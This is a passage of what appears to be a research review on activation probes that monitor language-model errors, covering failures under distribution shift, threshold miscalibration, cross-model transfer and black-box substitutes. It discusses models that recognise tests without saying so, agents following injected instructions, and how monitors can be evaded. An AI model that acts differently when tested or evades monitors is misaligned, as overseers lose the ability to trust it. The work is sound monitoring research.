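Probes trained on trivia did poorly on mathematics, and smaller changes of topic can also make probes perform worse. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.783 for detectors tested on the subject area they were built for and 0.563 on other areas. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a linear probe nor an improved version transferred reliably between sets of factual questions. Some detectors transfer better than others. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes a detector that takes the question into account. After training on general questions, it beat Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on biomedical ones by more than 0.10 for all four models tested.

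Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared probes with the model's confidence, which needs almost no fitting. They had two models write programs and then give a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. They trained probes to predict whether the program passed its tests and, separately, whether the verdict was right. The table gives AUROCs for both the probes and confidence. For programs, confidence is the probability the model gave to "Yes", meaning the program is correct. For verdicts, it is the probability of whichever answer the model gave, "Yes" or "No".

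| Model and target | Probe, same programming language | Probe, new language | Confidence, same language | Confidence, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, program | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, verdict | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

Confidence barely changed. On GPT-OSS's programs, the probe's lead of 0.16 almost disappeared in a new language. An operator whose users write in several languages would therefore badly overestimate what activations add if it tested the probe in only one.

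Verdict probes also failed on a new kind of task. When Campos and colleagues moved from algorithm puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries, the probe for Qwen's verdicts scored 0.480, compared with 0.639 for one trained on the practical tasks. The probe for program correctness transferred better (0.656 against 0.688), largely because it detected problems the model tends to fail. Among programs written for the same problem, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64 in a new language.

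A probe restricted to six directions had some success. The directions were chosen because copying one program's values along them into another program's activations also carried over the verdict. In a new language, this probe scored 0.728 on Qwen's verdicts and beat the best ordinary method by an average of 0.042. It had no clear advantage on GPT-OSS or in predicting whether programs were correct.

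Changing who wrote the answers can reduce a probe's accuracy just as much. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a direction learned from prepared pairs of right and wrong answers scored 0.943 on such pairs but 0.477 on text the model had written itself. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a similar failure for a probe trained to recognise valid reasoning, which was accurate on new cases of the kinds it had trained on but at chance or below on cases the model had misjudged.

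Probes can keep working on new questions when the task keeps the same form. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested frozen probes on six models that had to track which items in a prompt belong together, changing the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference one at a time. After each change, the probes still outperformed the models' own confidence on all six models, by 0.100 on average.

### Directions that do not transfer

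In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it judged that a prompt was a test, and to leave this judgement out of its reasoning. The probes had to predict the sign from activations before the model wrote it.

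Four of the ten probes used the average difference between activations for prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce ordinary use. Their median AUROCs across four benchmarks were only 0.45 to 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three benchmarks. The high score may reflect wording, because a BBH prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test, had a median AUROC of 0.661.

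Pushing the activations along the direction that scored 0.931 still changed the model's behaviour, raising the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 41% on one set of harmful requests. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without predicting when it will occur.

The probes may have failed largely because an explicit announcement is very different from the cues in an exam question. Donnelly and colleagues also fitted the probes to the original model but applied them to the fine-tuned one, so the change of model may have contributed.

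### Predicting success before long reasoning

A probe that reads only the question has to predict the result of work the model has not yet done. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, William Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well such probes work as models reason for longer. In their main tests on mathematics, they sampled five answers to each question and recorded whether the most common one was right. They trained linear probes to predict this from activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.761 for a classifier based on the question's words and 0.68 for one based on the question's length.

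Questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) also had difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). But for GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the probe was detecting more than how hard people find a question.

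The researchers used the probes to route each question to one of five options: two small Qwen-based models, or GPT-OSS at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The router picks the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight to give to cost. These are the results on MATH.

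| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The paper highlights a 70% cost saving relative to high effort, but always using medium effort saves about as much. The router answered 0.7 percentage points more questions correctly than medium effort did, or about 35 of the 5,000, and cost 7% more. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the router got 28 of 30 questions right, as many as the best option, and cost about a third less. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as the router and cost no more.

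### Whether the signal is gone or harder to read

As GPT-OSS's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's average AUROC across three question sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network scored 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still present but harder for a linear probe to read. The scores on the individual question sets give little support for this interpretation.

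| Questions | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Neural network, high effort | Words only, low effort | Words only, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.339 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.625 |

The neural network's lead comes entirely from AIME. At high effort, GPT-OSS got only two of the 30 AIME questions wrong, so the difference between the linear probe's 0.375 and the neural network's 0.858 depends on how each ranked those two wrong answers. The linear probe did better on MATH and GSM8K. The two probes' identical AMC scores may be a reporting error, because the paper also gives them identical scores at low and medium effort.

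The linear probe's drops in performance on GSM8K and AMC are more believable because they were measured on more errors. But the classifier that uses only the question's words also got worse, by about half as much on GSM8K and two-thirds as much on AMC. Success at high effort therefore seems harder to predict from the question by any method. More reasoning may fix the errors that were easy to foresee and leave those that depend on a later misstep. In that case, the signal the probe needs does not exist until the model starts working on the question.

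*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives some support for this. It used probes to predict a model's answer from its activations before it began reasoning. On all but one dataset, the probes did considerably worse on GPT-OSS-20B than on models without reasoning training. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out most of the answer during the chain of thought.

### Probing during the reasoning

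If so, a probe should do better once the model has started reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH and probed the final layer at ten points along the way. The average AUROC was 0.84 after only four tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100. A baseline using token entropy and length scored 0.59 after eight tokens.

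That baseline doesn't account for difficulty. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a monitor that used only a problem's group would score 0.77. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, though part of that performance could reflect differences in difficulty within each group.

David attributes the probe's later decline to the problems that remained, which were mostly hard. By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 attempts were still running. But the model's output was also limited to 512 tokens, so many of these attempts may never have finished. Judging by its accuracy figures, Qwen gave about 620 wrong answers in all. If unfinished attempts counted as wrong, the probe may largely have predicted which problems need more than 512 tokens. Kirin found that such limits can badly distort labels. On school mathematics,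 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but 94.2% of the readable answers were correct with a limit of 448.

Bulut found that the probe's score fell from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. A changing set of problems can't explain this decline, because the set of attempts stayed the same up to token 128. Bulut concludes that the probe relied on information about the prompt, which fades from the latest token's activations as the model writes.

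Probes can detect errors again once the model finishes reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) probed two Qwen3 models after long attempts at hard mathematics problems. The probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked.

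Restarting the model from many points in each failed attempt helped show which errors the probe missed. In some attempts, the model could still have succeeded until one step, after which almost every restart failed. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of these attempts as more likely right than wrong, compared with only 47% of attempts that restarting could have rescued at any point. A probe with a different training design gave the second group the higher percentage, so the activations alone don't determine the pattern. But no single probe located the step after which restarts almost always failed better than a rule that guessed its position from the length of the reasoning.

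### How a threshold fails

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and a probe with 60% recall catches 12,000 of the 20,000 errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 correct answers, so 55% of the flagged answers are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it flags 49,000 correct answers, and only about 20% of the flagged answers are wrong.

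An operator can get more false alarms than the threshold was meant to allow. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test tasks. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

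Long reasoning increases the chance of a false alarm if the probe checks it repeatedly. With a false-positive rate of 5% per check and ten independent checks, the probe would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of correct answers at least once.

Scores that depend on a threshold can also fall just because errors are rarer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. Its probe scored 0.76 overall but only 0.40 on text from two models with error rates of about 10%. If a monitor has 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, its F1 would drop from 0.80 to 0.44 when the error rate falls from 50% to 10%, even though the monitor is no worse at telling errors from correct answers.

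### Recalibration and the labels it needs

Recalibration adjusts a probe's scores without retraining it. A common method, Platt scaling, takes a score s and fits two numbers, a and k, to labelled answers:

p = sigmoid(a·s + k)

Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking as long as a is positive, so it can correct a constant shift in the scores. A probe that no longer ranks errors above correct answers needs new training examples instead.

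If only the error rate has changed, from π_old to π_new, the operator can correct each probability using

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For example, a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers might give an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of answers are wrong in use, the corrected odds are 0.18 to 1, a probability of 16%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) credits this kind of correction to Saerens and colleagues, and cites work by Lipton and colleagues on detecting and correcting for such changes in proportion.

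An operator can estimate the new error rate from the number of alarms only if recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same. In the example of a million answers, 61,000 alarms could mean that 2% of answers are wrong and the false-positive rate has risen to 5%, or that 8.6% of answers are wrong and the false-positive rate is still 1%. About 20% of alarms would be real in the first case and 85% in the second. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that unlabelled data can reveal a shift but cannot certify new thresholds unless the kind of shift is known. An operator can certify them with a labelled sample from the new conditions.

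Gao gives the minimum number of correct answers, m, needed to set a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below α with 95% confidence:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Setting a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 correct answers, and a limit of 1% takes 299. The threshold is the highest probe score among those answers, which must be independent and come from the conditions in which the probe will run. Measuring recall requires examples of errors as well. If 2% of answers are wrong, an operator has to label about 5,000 random answers to find 100 errors, and a recall of 60% measured on those errors would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

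Resetting a probe's threshold with very few labelled examples can improve or reduce its accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. When the share of positive cases differed from training, resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 93% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. The same procedure reduced accuracy when the share had not changed.

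### Testing how long a probe lasts

The most useful evidence would be a record of one probe over many months of ordinary use. The operator would keep the probe and its threshold unchanged, label a random sample of answers each month, and report AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate. Reporting the same figures for token entropy and a text monitor would help explain any decline. If all three got worse, the errors had probably become harder to detect, but if only the probe did, its training was probably out of date. The results would apply only to models trained without the probe, since training a model against a monitor may teach it to evade that monitor.

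Before deploying a probe, developers can test it on data that differs from its training and validation data, as Kramár and colleagues did with all their test sets. Changing the topic, format, error rate and length of reasoning one at a time would show which changes make the probe fail.

For long reasoning, researchers also need to know how predictable success is before the model starts. They could sample 100 attempts at each question at every effort level, with a token limit high enough for nearly all of them to finish. They could then use each question's success rate in half of the attempts to predict the other half. The AUROC of this prediction would approximate the best that any monitor could do from the question alone. If it fell as fast as the probe's AUROC as effort increased, extra effort would have made the outcome less predictable. If it stayed high while the probe's AUROC fell,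 the probe would be missing information that predicts success. Researchers could then train larger probes on more examples to test whether the activations contain that information.

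## Why a probe built for one model does not fit another

A probe usually stops working when an operator replaces the target model. Its weights apply to specific positions in one model's activation vectors, and the same position in another model may represent something unrelated. The operator can usually keep using a text monitor, because its input is in the same language whichever model wrote it.

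The most obvious obstacle is size. Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers and those in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048, so you can't multiply a probe for one model by an activation from the other. Llama also has 32 layers and Qwen has 36, and it isn't obvious which layer of one corresponds to a given layer of the other.

Two models of the same size can represent the same information differently. Each layer processes its input vector using matrices of weights. In most current models, rotating every vector and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the output text exactly the same. Little in training therefore leads two models to the same orientation.

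Suppose a model's activation vector has only two numbers, and is (1, 0) when the answer is wrong and (−1, 0) when it is right. The probe w = (1, 0) gives these scores of 1 and −1, which separates them perfectly. A second model encodes the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for a wrong answer and also 0 for a right one. The signal is as strong as before, and the probe (0, 1) would separate the two perfectly. If the rotation were 180 degrees instead, the old probe would give every right answer a higher error score than every wrong one.

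When an activation has 4,096 numbers, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a probe that points in a random direction usually picks up less than 2% of the signal's strength.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same vector length and number of layers. Their probes read activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, and predicted either the option it would choose or the correct option. Such probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on the model they were built for. When the researchers moved them unchanged to the other model, the average was 0.480. Results for single tasks ranged from 0.196, which is close to a reversed ranking, to 0.695.

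### Updates, relatives and strangers

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so most of its coordinates should stay roughly the same. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught them to refuse. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Storing the larger model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. So a small update can weaken a probe considerably without making it useless, though longer fine-tuning could do more damage.

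Models of different sizes in one family share much of their training data and design, but their activation vectors usually differ in length, so a probe built for one usually can't run on another. An unrelated model may also differ in its training data, token vocabulary and style of reasoning. In both cases, the operator needs a new probe or a way to translate between the models. Every method below requires the new model's activations, whereas an observer model needs only the new model's text.

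The most dependable remedy is to train a new probe on the new model's answers. The operator can reuse the old questions but not the old correctness labels, because the new model will get different questions wrong. Labeling the new answers can be expensive, and it may be impossible when the new model runs on private data that the probe's developer can't see. The other remedies are meant to work without new labels.

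### Mapping one set of activations onto the other

If the second model is just a rotated copy of the first, it is enough to rotate its activations back. To estimate the rotation, researchers run both models on the same prompts and look for a matrix M that turns each new activation into the old one as closely as possible, by minimising the average of

‖M·h_new − h_old‖²

They then apply the old probe to M·h_new. In the two-number example, M turns (0, 1) back into (1, 0), so the old probe works again. The prompts need no labels, because the method only has to match the two models' activations for each prompt.

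Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps of this general kind for 42 pairings of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MATCHA, estimates each layer of the old model from a prompt-dependent weighted mixture of all the new model's layers, so there is no need to decide which layers correspond. A matrix and a small neural network then convert the mixture into the old model's coordinates. They trained the maps on about 1,000 general conversations.

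The maps are good by one measure, since for 81% to 85% of test prompts, the old model's activation closest to the mapped one came from the same prompt. But when the researchers used the maps to transfer a probe for wrong answers on TriviaQA, the average AUROC was only 0.658 to 0.693, depending on the models' relative sizes. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 0.646 to 0.664. These results compare the maps with one another, not with a probe trained on the monitored model. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give a rough idea of how much transfer lowers AUROC. They averaged 0.78 on TriviaQA without transfer, though mostly on larger models.

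A map from the new model's activations to the old model's can be accurate overall and still lose the error signal, because fitting it by squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose one number in the old model's vector represents the topic and is 10 or −10, while another represents an error and is 1 or −1. A map that gets the topic exactly right and always sets the error number to 0 turns (10, 1) into (10, 0). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. Yet a probe for errors would do no better than chance on the mapped vectors, even though a probe for the topic would work as well as before.

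Something like this may have happened in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict whether a step in a chain of thought was important, meaning that the model could not reach the correct answer without it. With equal numbers of important and removable steps, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and probes on the next-to-last layer were right 77% to 83% of the time. The researchers then fitted linear maps between the activations of five reasoning models. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones, but the probes' accuracy on them was only 50% to 70%. Accuracy was 65% to 70% among three models from the DeepSeek family, and 50% to 55% when a probe from GPT-OSS-20B was applied to activations from any other model.

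The other models' activations also contained the information, since new probes trained on one model's activations predicted the importance of steps in another model's reasoning about as well as that model's own probe did. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the models may represent importance in different ways, or that the map may fail to recover the part of the vector that the probe uses. Their results don't show which explanation is right. An operator should judge a map by testing the transferred probe on labelled answers, because the probe can fail even when the cosine similarity is high.

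### Describing activations by their neighbours

Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a map. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run every model on them. For each new case, they measure the angle between its activation vector h and each anchor's vector a_i:

angle_i = arccos( h·a_i / (‖h‖ ‖a_i‖) )

With 300 anchors, this gives a list of 300 angles for any model, whatever the length of its vectors. The researchers train the probe on these lists instead of the activations.

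Angles are useful here because rotation doesn't change them. Suppose the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new question's activation points 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. If a second model rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees, the angles are still 30 and 60, and the probe gives the same score. Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all layers into one before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 131,072 numbers.

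Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so the researchers tested whether this works on three kinds of task. The trivia probes predict which option is correct. The safety probes predict whether another model, Llama Guard, would label a response unsafe. The mathematics probes average the activations over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predict whether its final answer will be right. Each model in a group of four or six served in turn as the new model, with probes taken from the others. The last column of the table gives AUROCs on the new model for the source probe that did best on the remaining models. Choosing the probe this way requires no labels from the new model.

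| Task | Own probe, ordinary | Own probe, anchors | Transferred, average | Transferred, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Converting activations to angles reduces a probe's performance on its own model only slightly, and improves it on mathematics. Trivia probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged 0.940 when anchored, compared with 0.480 when unchanged.

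The paper's headline is that transferred probes keep at least 85% of a model's own anchored performance. It measures this as

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (own AUROC − 0.5)

On MATH, the share is 0.280/0.318, or 88%. But the 85% is the lowest of the averages for each kind of task, so individual datasets can fall below it. The share is 81% on BeaverTails and only 59% on the two-option TruthfulQA questions. The loss is also larger at a threshold an operator might use. At a 10% false-positive rate on BeaverTails, a model's own anchored probe caught 82% of the unsafe responses, and the transferred probe caught 64%.

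The MATH result matters most for monitoring errors, because the labels record whether each model got the problem right. The transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model, but scored 0.038 lower than the new model's own anchored probe. It also had some success when both the model and the questions changed, scoring 0.705 on the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe used on the model it was trained on.

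But when the new model was GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred MATH probe had an AUROC of only 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results scored 0.787, so the model's activations did contain a usable signal. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some parts of its network, and Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause, but they can't separate it from other differences. The trivia probes had transferred to the same model with an average of 0.944, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. An operator without labels would not know that the MATH probe was performing close to chance. A small labeled sample would be enough to detect a failure this large, since with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06.

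Anchors also seemed to protect probes against updates, though much of the protection may have come from combining layers. After the refusal training described above, anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012 on the larger Qwen model and 0.042 on the smaller one. Anchored probes that read a single layer lost 0.065 to 0.130 on the larger model, more than the ordinary probes, which also read a single layer each. An ordinary probe on all six layers would have been a fairer comparison.

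### Reading the model's choice

The trivia scores are less relevant to error monitoring than they appear. The probe predicts which option is correct, and that label is the same for every model. Transferred probes can also predict which option the new model is about to choose, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. A probe that predicted only the model's choice would still score well on any model that usually chooses correctly, but it would be useless for catching errors because it would mark every answer as correct.

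A test on three Llama models fits this explanation in part. The table shows AUROCs for anchored probes on two-option MMLU questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe from the smallest model did much better on the largest model than on its own. Bakker and Louizos note that a developer could therefore build a probe cheaply on a small model and use it on a large one. That may work for finding the correct option, but the large model presumably gets far more answers right, and the probe may simply be reading those answers from its activations. Across all the trivia tasks and models, how well probes transferred to a new model closely tracked the accuracy of that model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

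The probes can't have been detecting only which option the model chose. On the two-option TruthfulQA questions, models chose the right option only 69% of the time, yet their own probes reached 0.89. The probes may also have detected knowledge the model didn't use, or a regularity in how the dataset words its false options. They lost much of this additional signal when transferred to other models.

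### What a transferred probe may leave behind

*Masked by Consensus* trained its outside probes on the target model's correctness labels and another model's activations. A transferred probe instead reads the new model's own activations, using a rule learned from the old model's correctness labels. It could detect a privileged signal, such as the new model's failure to recall a fact that the old model knew, but only if both models represent recall in a similar way. A question's difficulty is more likely to remain detectable after transfer, because every model can extract much of it from the question and the old model's labels reflect it.

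Little correctness information of any kind seems to transfer between models in Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026). They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The 14 models in their main comparison answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Transferred probes were right 66% of the time on average. Always predicting the new model's more common outcome, correct or incorrect, would have been right 62.9% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 55%.

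The margin of about three points was fairly consistent, since the probes did better than always guessing the more common outcome for 78 of 91 pairs of models. It may also understate how well the probes transfer. The models' own accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%, so a probe built for a strong model will predict too many correct answers from a weak one. The probe could still rank answers usefully even when its threshold is badly wrong, and an AUROC would have shown this.

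Usama and Chang also measured the similarity of the models' activations, using a score that is unaffected by rotation and equals 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models got right, and 0.830 on those that at least ten got right. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern (0.76 and 0.89). A transferred probe should detect shared failures most easily if models are most alike where they fail together. Untrained models with random weights also scored 0.864, so models can score high without having learned anything in common.

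Bakker and Louizos's result on MATH is at least compatible with a probe that mostly measures question difficulty. Its AUROC of 0.780 is close to the 0.761 that Lugoloobi and colleagues got on MATH from the question's words alone, though for a different model.

Information lost in transfer was not necessarily privileged. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, the importance of a reasoning step was available to every model, yet mapping still lost most of it. The transfer losses in the table above are mostly larger than the advantage of about 0.02 that Ashuach and colleagues found for own probes on factual disagreements. They found no consistent advantage on mathematics.

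Some of the signal lost when a probe is transferred to another model may be useful only for a particular style of prompt. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, the average AUROC of models' own anchored probes fell by 0.081, while that of the chosen transferred probes changed by only 0.011, which put the transferred probes ahead. They tentatively suggest that a model's own probe relies partly on features that work only for that model and that style of prompt.

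None of these four papers reports a test of whether transfer keeps the shared difficulty signal and drops the privileged one. Bakker and Louizos's trivia labels can't be used for this test because they don't depend on the model. Their MATH labels do depend on the model, but Bakker and Louizos scored the probes on all problems together, where shared difficulty can account for much of the result.

Researchers could directly test whether a transferred probe detects more than the difficulty that questions share across models. They would use factual questions that exactly one of two models gets right, with each model right on half of them and the two halves similarly difficult. They would then train a probe on a third model, apply it to both models' activations, and count how often it predicts a higher chance of success for the model that was right. A probe that detects only shared difficulty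 should do this about half the time. A clearly higher rate would mean that the probe detects something specific to each model. Repeating the comparison with each model's own probe would show how much of that signal was lost in the transfer.

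## What can be done when activations are out of reach

A model's developer can always read its activations, and so can anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model. Customers of a closed service can't use an activation monitor because the model runs on the developer's computers and they receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They can instead ask the model more questions, have a second model read its answers, or rely on someone with better access.

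### What customers get, and why they don't get more

Having a model's weights matters more than hosting it. If a company hosts Llama-3.1-8B for an operator, the operator can feed each question and answer through its own copy and recompute the activations in a single pass. Its copy has to match the host's closely, and the input has to include any instructions the host adds to the prompt. *Grounding Probes* reports that an accidental mismatch in numerical precision lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, though Bakker and Louizos saw almost no change when they stored a model's weights at lower precision.

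A customer of a closed service can't recompute a model's activations, and services differ in what they return. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) point out in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* that some services give no probabilities. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they had the logits of only the five most likely tokens. Customers also may not see all of a model's reasoning. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought, but the list of what it provided did not include activations.

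Developers have commercial reasons to withhold activations. Sam and colleagues cite work by Finlayson and colleagues showing that even full logits leak proprietary information. Suppose a model has activation vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It computes each list of 100,000 logits by multiplying a fixed matrix by an activation vector, so every list is a weighted sum of the matrix's 8,192 columns. Someone who collects 10,000 such lists can calculate how many independent columns are needed to produce them, which gives the length of the vectors. Activations would reveal that length directly and give a competitor much more information than text for training a copy.

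Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons would apply to activations.

The amount of data is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per number, all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B produce about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 260 megabytes for a 200-token answer. But a probe that reads one layer at one token needs only 16 kilobytes.

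### Asking the target model more questions

The simplest substitute is to ask the target model whether its answer is right, which often works badly. Sam and colleagues ask about 50 questions instead and train a classifier to interpret the replies. GPT-4 wrote 40 of the questions. Typical ones are "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" The program puts each question to the model separately, after the original question and answer, and records

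z_j = p("Yes") / [p("Yes") + p("No")]

for question j. It adds the model's confidence before and after answering and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options. A linear predictor then estimates whether the answer is right, using the same formula as a linear probe but with these few dozen numbers in place of an activation vector.

This can work even when the replies aren't truthful. If a model is slightly less likely to answer "Yes" to "Are your responses free from bias?" when it has made a mistake, the predictor can learn to use that difference. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text still gave some signal, though generally less.

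Sam and colleagues compared the method with a probe on the last token's activations. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether two Llama 3 models answered correctly.

| Questions | 8B, follow-ups | 8B, probe | 70B, follow-ups | 70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.953 | 0.712 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.894 | 0.707 |
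| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.840 | 0.786 | 0.901 | 0.865 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 0.678 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.545 | 0.551 |
| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.790 | 1.000 |

The follow-up questions beat the probe in 12 of 21 comparisons, including those on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Their largest leads were on the first two datasets, where the model writes a free-form answer, and were partly due to a weak probe. On Natural Questions, the model's reply to a single question about its confidence also beat the probe by a wide margin, scoring 0.850 for the 8B model and 0.798 for the 70B model. Orgad and colleagues' results on trivia suggest that probing a better-chosen token might have narrowed the gap.

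The probe's perfect score on DHate is suspicious too. If the 70B model called nearly every text hateful, it would be right exactly when the text was hateful, and the probe could predict whether it was right just by recognising hate speech.

The method did less well on closed models, which are where customers need it. For each dataset, the next table compares it with the best of the other methods Sam and colleagues tried, such as sampling several answers or using the top five logits.

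| Questions | GPT-3.5, follow-ups | GPT-3.5, best other | GPT-4o-mini, follow-ups | GPT-4o-mini, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.706 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| SQuAD | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.792 | 0.560 |

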